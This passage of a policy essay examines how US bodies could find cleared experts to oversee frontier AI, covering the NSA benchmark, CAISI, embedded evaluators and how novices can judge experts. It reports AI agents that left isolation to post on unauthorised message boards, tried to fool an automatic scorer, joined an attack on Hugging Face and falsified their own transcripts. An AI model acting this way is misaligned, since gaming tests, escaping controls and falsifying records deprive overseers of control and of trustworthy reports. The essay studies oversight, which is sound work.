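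Very little is public about the people who do the NSA's testing. The agency says its AI Security Center has decades of expertise and "the most exceptional and technically superior talent". Outsiders cannot check this, and the description gives no staff numbers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the order leaves unclear what resources the benchmark will get and which organisations should do the technical work. The order provides no new money.

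The NSA has enormous experience in breaking into computers, and it employs people who can tell a serious vulnerability from a trivial one. It also uses frontier models. In Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, current and former officials describe the agency trying out Mythos on the defences of US military networks and on weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Using a model for real work is a good way to learn what it can do. But the NSA wants "access to all the models", as its deputy director Tim Kosiba put it in August, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that supply them.

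Kosiba did not say which companies were taking part, or whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model. It was unclear whether the programme was fully running.

The final decision belongs to General Joshua Rudd, whom the Senate confirmed as director in March by 71 votes to 29. Rudd spent his career in special operations. The Record reports that he has no experience in cyber operations or signals intelligence, and that Senator Ron Wyden opposed him for that reason. The agency had gone almost a year with only an acting head after Trump fired General Timothy Haugh in April 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2026). It was also losing staff as the administration tried to cut thousands of jobs there.

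Rudd needs subordinates who will tell him what a benchmark score doesn't measure, and he needs to recognise when they have left something out. He doesn't need to run the benchmark himself, just as a judge doesn't need to run a DNA test. The alert list is an example of what can go wrong when nobody at the NSA fully understands a system.

Tech Policy Press has criticised the order for weak transparency and accountability. The order gives Congress and its auditors no role. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian agency in charge, arguing that the work should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". CAISI's experience suggests that putting a civilian agency in charge would help only if the law also protected the agency's right to publish.

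### "Broke into" or "found weaknesses in"?

One of the NSA's tests became public, in two versions. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, told a Senate hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing the head of the NSA.

An anonymous US official later gave a more modest account in the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). According to the official, Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had used the model to look for weaknesses in highly secure systems. It had found some within hours, though that did not mean it could have exploited them in that time.

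A security engineer would see a model that can break into nearly every classified system in a few hours as an emergency, but a model that only finds weaknesses as an excellent tool for defenders. Many vulnerabilities are hard to use, because an attacker needs some other access first or another defence gets in the way.

Rudd may have simplified the result when he told Warner about it, or Warner may have simplified it at the hearing. The official may also have been playing it down. Nobody has published the results, so outsiders can't tell. Warner is one of the better-informed legislators on technology, and he made money in mobile phones before he entered politics. If he misunderstood, many of his colleagues would have too. A useful follow-up question would have been how many systems the model broke all the way into without human help.

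### Did the testers influence the decision on Mythos and Fable?

Ten days after signing the order, the administration directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to selected users because of its hacking ability, and had just released Fable 5, a more restricted version, to the public. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, but it said the concern the government had raised did not justify this.

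CAISI appears to have tested the model only days earlier, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on what it could do. The directive formally came from the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI.

Yet they seem to have been peripheral to the discussion. Transformer, citing Politico, names seven officials who weighed in at first, including Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, but not Fall. Bessent does not oversee AI testing, but Amazon contacted him with its worries about the safety of Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials the following Monday. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, and the administration later lifted the restrictions.

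Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on what happened, and that the centre played a similarly small role when the government delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. This conclusion is plausible, but it rests partly on who attended which meetings, and CAISI's findings could have reached Lutnick in a memo that no reporter saw. Part of the decision also wasn't technical, since no test can determine how much risk from foreign users a government should accept.

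The dispute centred on a technical question, whether Anthropic's models were better than others at finding and exploiting flaws in software. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the administration that the models were "quite good" at this but "not uniquely good". If they were right, the directive took a tool away from defenders while attackers could use something similar. The case for treating these two models differently from the rest would be much stronger if the experts were wrong.

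Testers could investigate this by giving several companies' models the same targets, tools and time, with the safeguards off. CAISI was well placed to do this because it had agreements with five leading developers, and it may have done so. But only days before the directive, officials had told it to stop publishing, so the public argument went on without its results. The experts' letter was not a neutral substitute, because many of its signers regularly used such models in their work.

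Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute. The officials who made the decision either did not foresee this or accepted it. If they did not foresee it, that would suggest they had not asked the people using the model.

### The White House takes closer control

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would work under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official said that trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

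By November the Associated Press was reporting that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political staff might alter or mute inconvenient findings. Others hoped the centre would gain influence and perhaps money.

Both could be right. If a tester had been in the room in June, someone might have asked for the comparison between Anthropic's models and their rivals. But a tester who works for the officials making a decision will find it harder to tell Congress that those officials ignored the evidence. The move would also take three senior people out of a small organisation that already lacked a permanent head.

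On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence since July, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force that will coordinate federal policy on AI. Clayton spent much of his career as a Wall Street lawyer and later chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. He has no background in the technology industry, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026).

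The reported charter names three vice-chairs:

- Andrew Ferguson, a lawyer who chairs the Federal Trade Commission.
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive.
- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and used to be a manager at a venture capital firm.

Michael and Kupor know the technology business well, but none of the four leaders is known for technical work on AI. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and the investor David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

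The Force has 120 days to report to Trump and Wiles, so its findings should arrive in early 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation among the Force's subjects. The Force will also consider whether developers should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, a sensible question after the attack on Hugging Face.

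Clayton expects to borrow ideas from how financial regulators manage risk. The comparison has some merit, because bank examiners also have to judge complicated models built by the company they are examining. But examiners can draw on long records of loans that went bad, and nobody has comparable records for frontier models.

Clayton can call on specialists from the NSA and CAISI for the Force's report, and Trump has separately asked his council of science advisers to report on the risks. The White House has released few details about the Force, so outsiders don't know whether anyone who has tested a frontier model will help write its findings.

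### Who explains the models to Congress?

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a classified briefing to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The briefings covered the hacking abilities of the companies' newest models, what these meant for power grids and other essential services, and Chinese efforts to copy American models. OpenAI had briefed several other committees that week, and Anthropic said it did so regularly.

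The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, said that such meetings help make sure Congress is "asking the right questions". They probably do, since the developers know their models best and few other people had used them in April. But the companies teaching the staff what to ask were the same ones that would have to answer. A briefer from Anthropic might explain well how its model finds software flaws but never mention how often the company's monitors miss disguised sabotage attempts.

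The secret programmes described earlier had the same weakness, because legislators learned about the NSA from its own staff. The committee has an advantage here because it can meet two rivals separately and ask each about the other's claims, though both may have an interest in avoiding some of the same subjects.

Members of the committee had also watched a demonstration of how models with disabled safeguards could help with a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Republican from Texas, called it "very scary", and his colleague Andy Ogles said that Congress was "light years behind".

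Demonstrations like this attract attention and correct the impression that the danger is only theoretical. They show that something can happen at least once, but a specialist would also want to know how many attempts it took, whether the instructions would have worked, and how much of the same material a search engine would have found.

Congress has some technical staff of its own. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) set up a science and technology team in 2019, which assesses new technologies and audits technical programmes. It is the closest thing Congress now has to its old Office of Technology Assessment. But the intelligence agencies have long resisted GAO auditors, and the order leaves those auditors out of the NSA's benchmark.

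Fellowship programmes such as TechCongress and those of the American Association for the Advancement of Science place engineers and scientists in congressional offices, usually for about a year. A fellow who arrives without a clearance could spend most of that year waiting for one, and even a fellow who is cleared promptly will leave just after learning how the committee works.

The Senate's intelligence authorisation bill for 2027 would bring the committees more information about AI. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes these provisions, among others:

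| Section | What it would require | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| 605 | A fellowship that sends intelligence employees to technology companies and back to their agencies | Expertise inside the agencies |
| 702 | A review of how the agencies use AI in choosing targets for lethal force | Evidence for the committees |
| 704 | A test-bed at the NSA's AI Security Center where outside researchers could study AI security, including tests before deployment | Expertise from outside the NSA |
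| 705 | Reports to the committees on new uses of AI before the agencies deploy them | Evidence for the committees, in time to act on it |
| 710 | An NSA study, with a briefing to Congress, of how well the government's process for handling software flaws copes with flaws in AI | Evidence for the committees |

Section 705 is perhaps the most valuable to an overseer, because a committee that hears about a system beforehand can still object to it. Section 704 could let university researchers catch mistakes that NSA staff missed, depending on what the centre lets them test. But none of the bill's sections on AI would give the committees a technical adviser, so the same staff would have to interpret more reports. Clayton, as intelligence director, would be responsible for several of these reports, including those on new uses of AI. He would be reporting to Congress on systems his own agencies wanted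 to use, while leading the president's task force on AI.

The committees will also lose some of what they learned in 2026. A Fortune headline described the November midterm elections as a Democratic sweep. If that includes the House, Garbarino will lose his chairmanship when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and some of the staff who attended the April briefings will probably leave too. Their successors will be new to the subject when the Super Intelligence Force's report is due.

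## Where could a cleared body find people who understand frontier AI?

A committee or task force that wanted its own specialists in frontier AI would have few people to recruit from. Many of them would be ineligible, because only US citizens can hold a full US security clearance. A foreign researcher can at most get limited access, below the Top Secret level.

### From 20,000 people to a few dozen

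There seems to be no careful count of the people who train and evaluate frontier models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats figures from the film *The AI Doc* that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 focus specifically on safety. These figures are a weak starting point because the article doesn't define either group, and the 20,000 may include many people who never train or test a model.

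The table works down from the film's first figure to the number of people a cleared US body might actually hire.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work on artificial general intelligence | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | The film's figure |
| Train or evaluate frontier models themselves | 10%, or 2,000 | 15%, or 3,000 | 25%, or 5,000 | Guess |
| Are US citizens | 30%, or 600 | 40%, or 1,200 | 60%, or 3,000 | Guess |
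| Would accept government pay and secrecy | 2%, or 12 | 5%, or 60 | 10%, or 300 | Guess |
| Have no disqualifying shares or ties, or would give them up | A third, or 4 | Half, or 30 | Two-thirds, or 200 | Guess |
| Get the clearance and still want the job | 70%, or 3 | 80%, or 24 | 90%, or 180 | Guess, though the length of the wait is known |

The middle column ends at 24 people, but the range runs from 3 to 180, so the exercise mainly shows how quickly the pool shrinks. The guesses are unlikely to be all too high or all too low.

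The guess about citizenship is low because the film's figure presumably covers the whole world and many leading AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. The guess about pay may matter most. The ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year. Special hiring rules let agencies offer somewhat more, but an experienced researcher at a leading developer can earn several times as much, a lot of it in shares. Money isn't everyone's main concern, and CAISI attracted Paul Christiano from this field. But if only 1% would take the job instead of 5%, the middle estimate falls from 24 to about 5.

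The safety specialists are an even smaller group. If the same rates applied to the film's 200 from the citizenship step onwards, fewer than two would be left. That is probably too low, since people who chose safety research may care more about the work and less about the salary. If a quarter of them were willing, with the other rates unchanged, there would be eight.

Twenty-four good people could do a great deal, but they would come from the same pool that supplies CAISI and independent evaluators such as METR. A cleared body that recruited well could therefore weaken the few groups that already check developers.

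### Eight months for a clearance

An initial Top Secret clearance for someone in industry takes 243 days on average, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances. It takes 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate the applicant and 126 to decide. Someone who applied at the end of June 2026, the month METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, would get the clearance around the end of February 2027. OpenAI has already released a successor to GPT-5.6 Sol.

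Other official figures are lower, mostly because they measure something else. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* gives 60 days, down from 157, for the kind of investigation that Top Secret clearances need, but this excludes the rest of the process and the slowest 10% of cases. Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, cites a government-wide average of 205 days for the whole Top Secret process and lists five official measures that cover different parts of it. She also noticed that the council first reported 104 days for a Secret clearance in one quarter, then later changed the figure to 92 without mentioning it. The GAO has found that overseers of the clearance system rely on some inaccurate or incomplete statistics, and that nobody measures some of the time at the start of the process.

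The Performance Accountability Council reports that about 80% of people going through vetting can start work before the final decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data. An early start would help a new overseer less than most recruits. The overseer could read published research while waiting, but would probably need the full clearance, and then a separate decision, before getting access to a compartment.

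According to the same document, the Defense Department takes about two days to accept someone who moves to a new post within the department and already has the right clearance. A government that expected to need AI specialists could therefore clear some in advance and call on them when a problem came up.

### Shares, loyalties and old knowledge

A developer's current and recent staff know most about how it trains its models, but their knowledge starts to go out of date when they leave. For example, OpenAI's agents began setting up unauthorised message boards during training in May 2026, and the practice became important in the attack on Hugging Face that July. A researcher who left the company in April might have known its training methods very well but never have heard of the boards.

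Some knowledge lasts longer. A good evaluator will still know how a test can go wrong or why a sample isn't random. But a former employee gradually loses track of what records exist, which team keeps them and which results colleagues privately distrust, and an overseer particularly needs to know these things.

Former employees may also own shares in the company they are checking. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules this out for its evaluators, and federal law generally bars government employees from working on matters that affect their investments. Selling the shares solves most of the problem, though shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Assigning the overseer to check a different developer doesn't remove the conflict, because someone who holds Anthropic shares could profit from a finding that delayed OpenAI.

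Loyalty is harder to deal with than a financial stake, which a person can sell. A former employee may have friends at the company, hope to go back, or have left angry. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. A cleared body would have good reason to listen to people like them, even though OpenAI could reasonably raise some doubts about their neutrality.

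A cooling-off period, during which a former employee may not judge their old employer, weakens their loyalty to it but also makes their knowledge less current. If the period lasted a year and the clearance process started only after it ended, their knowledge would be about 20 months old at their first briefing as an overseer.

People who have never worked for a developer usually lack current knowledge of frontier AI, because developers keep their training methods secret and universities can't afford to train frontier models. Academics have to learn mostly from what the companies publish. JASON's 2017 report on AI, written by excellent scientists, described the engineering well but misjudged where the field was heading.

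I think a cleared body should accept some former employees of AI companies if they sell their shares, declare their ties publicly and work alongside someone with no such ties. A panel without them would have no conflicts of interest, but it couldn't tell when a briefer had left something out.

### Six days inside OpenAI

A small team with the right skills and enough access can learn a lot in a short time, as METR and Redwood Research found when they investigated the Hugging Face attack together. Three people, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, four weeks after they agreed the terms with the company.

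The attack began during a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to exploit known flaws in software. Perhaps 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be exploited. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some with impossible tasks found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. Roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

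On the first visit, OpenAI gave the team about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. It supplied about 200 more when the team asked, but the full set of messages arrived only late on the last day. The team reported that it could not draw confident conclusions. On the second visit, the team took a random sample of messages and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. The results suggested that the team's transcripts covered only a minority of the agents' activity. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and found coverage of roughly 30%, according to Redwood Research's published account of the visits.

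OpenAI then collected about 1,200 transcripts with a simple search that the team could check. They sampled another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six to a particular agent. They couldn't trace the remaining one. This convinced them that they had nearly everything.

The team learned only on its third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records, so that a transcript showed a different command from the one the agent had run. It found at least 96 cases, all of them small trials. Without the extra transcripts, the team would have had only OpenAI's first selection, and its findings would have been incomplete. An overseer could copy the team's method without knowing much about machine learning, by picking some records at random from one source and checking whether they turn up in another.

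The investigation also had serious limits, and METR is unusually frank about them:

- OpenAI set the dates the team could examine. How the behaviour arose in training, whether the company's safeguards worked, and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems were all outside the agreed scope.
- The team couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident.
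- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, though the private version had more than 100. METR says that, except where the report notes it, the company removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions.
- The team knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. They say this affected some judgement calls during drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

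They also had far too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. It wrote well over a thousand pages, made mistakes that the team sometimes took a while to notice, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. It once described an agent submitting malicious code under a harmless-looking label without making clear that this was deceptive. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the team could not rule out that the model had lied to them, although they didn't catch it doing so.

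OpenAI did not pay METR for the work but gave the team free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. If all three people were there on all six days, that is about $22,000 per person per day, far more than any of them would be paid. The $400,000 is also 4% of CAISI's annual funding from Congress. A cleared body would need a budget for computing as well as staff, or would have to accept computing from the developer under review. It would also need a model it could trust inside the compartment, and the only one available might be the developer's own.

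These three people were checking one incident. According to The Decoder, METR has said a full investigation could take weeks or months, including an examination of how training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work.

### Hiring specialists, borrowing them or convening a panel

Permanent staff would have time to learn how a developer keeps its records and whom to ask, as Diane Roark did at the NSA. They would go through the clearance process once and could follow up on earlier findings. A dozen specialists paid $200,000 each would cost $2.4 million a year in salaries, or perhaps $5 million with benefits and secure offices, not counting computing. That is affordable compared with the roughly $20 million a year that the Office of Technology Assessment used to cost. If the specialists worked for Congress, neither a developer nor the White House could easily dismiss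 them.

But permanent staff would lose touch with current practice, and developers would make the most tempting job offers to the best of them. Such a body would have to let people leave for a year or two and then take them back, which would again raise the worries about shares and loyalty.

Secondments, in which an employer lends someone for a fixed period, bring in fresher knowledge. Universities and non-profits already lend people to federal agencies, and fellowship programmes do something similar for Congress. A secondment costs the government little if the employer keeps paying the salary. That might be acceptable if the employer is a university, but it would be a bad arrangement if the employer were a developer the person was supposed to check. As with congressional fellows, the wait for a clearance could use up most of a one-year secondment, so secondments would work best for people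 the government had cleared beforehand.

A standing panel like JASON could attract people who would never leave their jobs. If 20% of the 1,200 citizens in the middle column would serve six weeks a year, instead of the 5% who would join full time, and the losses at the later steps were the same, the panel would have 96 members. They would do about 11 person-years of work annually, less than half of what 24 full-time staff would do, but they would have a wider range of skills.

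But many of the best-informed members would still work for developers and hold their shares. If only a fifth of the volunteers were free of such ties, the panel would shrink to 38 people, who could do about four and a half years' worth of work between them. The government can waive its conflict rules for part-time advisers, but members from competing companies would then read each other's secrets, which the companies would surely resist. A panel without company employees would consist largely of academics.

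JASON shows that such a panel can be long-lived and inexpensive. But a panel on frontier models could not keep to a summer timetable. It would need to send three or four members at a few days' notice, as METR and Redwood Research did, and might have to do so several times a year.

### Laboratories that already have clearances

A great advantage of the proposal to use federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) is that many of their staff are already cleared. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains the proposal in more detail. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the paper, objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director both help set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decide which models meet it.

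She names four centres that could act as outside assessors:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center.
- The Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses.
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.
- The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University.

All four have worked on AI and computer security, and they already deal with the agencies that are building the benchmark. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The procedure would resemble the government's process for approving cloud computing services, in which an outside assessor examines the product and officials then decide whether to authorise it.

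Liu argues that the centres would be independent because their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. This is an advantage over most other candidates. But the centres do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A centre might hesitate to tell its main customer that the NSA's benchmark was badly designed. JASON had several customers, and needed the others when the Pentagon tried to close it down. An FFRDC that also reported to Congress would be in a stronger position.

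Liu acknowledges that another assessor would add time and expense, but calls this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. She doesn't estimate the expense. It is also unclear how many people at the four centres have trained or closely studied a frontier model. Someone with experience in computer security should be able to find faults in a hacking benchmark, but would need other expertise to judge whether training had taught a model to hide its reasoning. FFRDCs aren't bound by the civil service pay scale, so they could pay more than an agency can, though probably still much less than a developer.

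### Evaluators with desks at the developers

The best-funded way to get the skill now comes from the developers. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had already called in January for rigorous outside assessment of leading developers' safety and security practices.

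Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this. Outsiders used to test a model's final version shortly before release. That would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Most of the agents involved came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release as a product. The White House's framework would probably have missed the attack too.

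Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI so far. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can insist on cuts in narrow categories, and METR can publicly disagree with a cut. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, so METR may have negotiated well.

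Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's team is not allowed to share its work even with METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects. This restriction protects secrets much as a compartment does, and has the same drawback.

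Anthropic's largest partner is Accenture, a consulting firm. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. That is at least $200 million a year each, or 20 times CAISI's annual funding from Congress. But Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership that dates from December 2025. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess, which would rule out Accenture.

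OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, on 16 November. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that the organisation's six staff on the project may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to thezvi.

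Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messaging system, and may talk freely only with employees the company has approved. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that if another employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Diane Roark learned about warrantless surveillance from people the NSA had not chosen for her. An assessor under these rules would find it much harder to build such contacts. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

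thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and that Transluce can't publish results about models the company uses only internally.

| Way to get the skill | Cost | Independence | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | Perhaps $5 million a year for a dozen people, plus computing (a guess) | Strong if they work for Congress | Office of Technology Assessment |
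| Secondments | Low if the employer keeps paying | Acceptable from a university, poor from a developer | Loans of staff to agencies; congressional fellowships |
| Standing panel | About $9 million a year for JASON | Depends on the members' other jobs and on having several customers | JASON |
| FFRDCs as assessors | Liu gives no price | No money from developers, but the Defense Department is their sponsor | Long experience of classified work, though not of judging frontier models |
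| Embedded evaluators | At least $2 billion over five years from Anthropic and Accenture together | The developer chooses them and decides what they see | Bank examiners, who work for a regulator |

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank, a developer can choose the evaluators and end their visit. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that the arrangement may achieve little if the findings barely influence a developer's decisions.

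Still, by early 2027 the embedded evaluators may know more about frontier models than anyone else outside the developers. If the government then classified a developer's work, evaluators without clearances would have to leave, and most would probably wait about eight months to get back in. The government could avoid this by clearing some of them now. METR's team at Anthropic can currently publish what it finds and object in public when the company cuts something, but as cleared overseers its members would need the government's permission to do either.

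## Can overseers who are not experts still check experts?

Since specialists in frontier AI are scarce, it matters how much overseers can do without them. One view is that overseers don't need to be experts. Elected overseers decide what a programme is for, how much risk the public should bear, and whether officials are honest and follow the rules. A machine-learning researcher has no special authority on these questions. When a decision depends on a technical point, the overseers can make the specialists explain it until an intelligent outsider can follow. If the specialists can't, the overseers have good reason to withhold approval.

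Much in the history of secret oversight supports the view that overseers who are not experts can check experts. A former FBI analyst led the staff who showed that much of the CIA's testimony on interrogation was inaccurate. Justice Department lawyers discovered what the NSA's alert list really contained. The privacy board, whose members were all lawyers at the time, looked for a case in which the phone-records programme had made a concrete difference and found none.

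According to *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994), some scholars assume that officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegating a decision to them amounts to giving it up, while others think oversight is enough to prevent this. *The Democratic Dilemma*, a later book by the same two political scientists, is fairly optimistic. It argues that people can learn from a better-informed speaker with doubtful motives if the speaker expects a penalty for lying or expects someone to check. A legislator who can cut a budget or recall a witness under oath can create these conditions without knowing any machine learning. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* adds that congressional oversight significantly affects what agencies do, even though Congress is not well designed for it.

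This is a serious argument, but it is mainly about dishonesty. A penalty for lying doesn't prevent a briefer from being sincerely wrong, as the NSA's witness on the alert list may have been. The threat of a check also won't deter a briefer who knows that nobody on the committee could carry one out. So an overseer still needs some way to tell which experts to believe.

### How a novice can choose between experts

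In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. His novice has no opinions on the subject, or too little confidence in them to use them. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thought a novice could sometimes have good reason to trust one expert over the other, and listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

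A novice has trouble judging an expert's argument directly, because many of its premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning only a specialist can tell whether they are true. The novice also can't tell how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. But a novice who watches a debate can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, which is modest evidence that the first knows more. Speed and polish are much weaker evidence, since a well-coached witness can have both. Secrecy usually removes the second expert, so the novice can't compare the two but can still check the parts of an argument that need no expertise, such as dates and arithmetic.

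Agreement looks like the easiest evidence to use, because the novice only has to count. Goldman shows with some probability theory when counting fails. Suppose an expert, X, declares a model safe. How far this should move a novice depends on how much likelier X is to say so if the model really is safe than if it isn't. When a second expert, Y, agrees, the combined ratio is

[P(X | safe) / P(X | unsafe)] × [P(Y | X, safe) / P(Y | X, unsafe)]

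where P(Y | X, safe) is the chance that Y calls a safe model safe, given that X already has. Say, with invented numbers, that X approves 80% of safe models and 40% of unsafe ones. The first ratio is then 2, and a novice who started at 50% should now be 67% confident. If Y is just as accurate and reaches a verdict independently, the second ratio is also 2, and the novice's confidence should rise to 80%. But if Y simply repeats whatever X says, the second ratio is 1 and the novice should stay at 67%. The same is true if Y agrees with X only some of the time, as long as Y is no likelier to agree when X is right.

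Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that a follower's agreement can still add something. He has a point, because when people choose carefully whom to follow, their choice gives a novice some evidence about the person they chose. People inside a compartment have less choice, since most of those who could agree with a briefer work on the same programme, read the same reports and answer to the same managers. An overseer would learn more from one specialist who had run a separate test than from ten who had read the results of the briefer's test.

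Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts, because a university that grants a degree vouches that the student has mastered methods its experts accept. An overseer can still look up a briefer's degrees and earlier jobs, but secrecy removes most later appraisals, such as reviews of published work and the opinions of rival laboratories. The briefer's security clearance only appraises whether the person will keep secrets.

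Secrecy has less effect on evidence about experts' interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports on research funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% when drug companies had funded it. An overseer without scientific training can ask a briefer about shares, bonuses and promotion. A bias shared by a whole field is harder for a novice to detect, because everyone the novice might ask has it. People who work on a secret programme usually have some interest in its continuing, and most people who would want it closed don't know it exists.

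Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only specialists can judge it now, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it was right. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, and there are too many possible answers for luck to explain it, a novice can infer that the person knows the subject. Experts identified this way can then vouch for others.

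Secrecy need not prevent overseers from using this kind of evidence, since a cleared overseer may be able to see both the prediction and the outcome. But someone has to write the prediction down and still be in the job when it can be checked, and members and officials leave their posts. The method also works badly for the claim an overseer may care about most, that a model will not cause a catastrophe, because that prediction will look correct until a catastrophe happens.

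Some philosophers object that it takes expertise to apply Goldman's criteria. A novice may not know whether an expert's reply answers a criticism, or whether a correct prediction was difficult. The objection is strong for arguments and credentials but weaker for track records, where the novice can at least see what happened.

### Inspections and complaints

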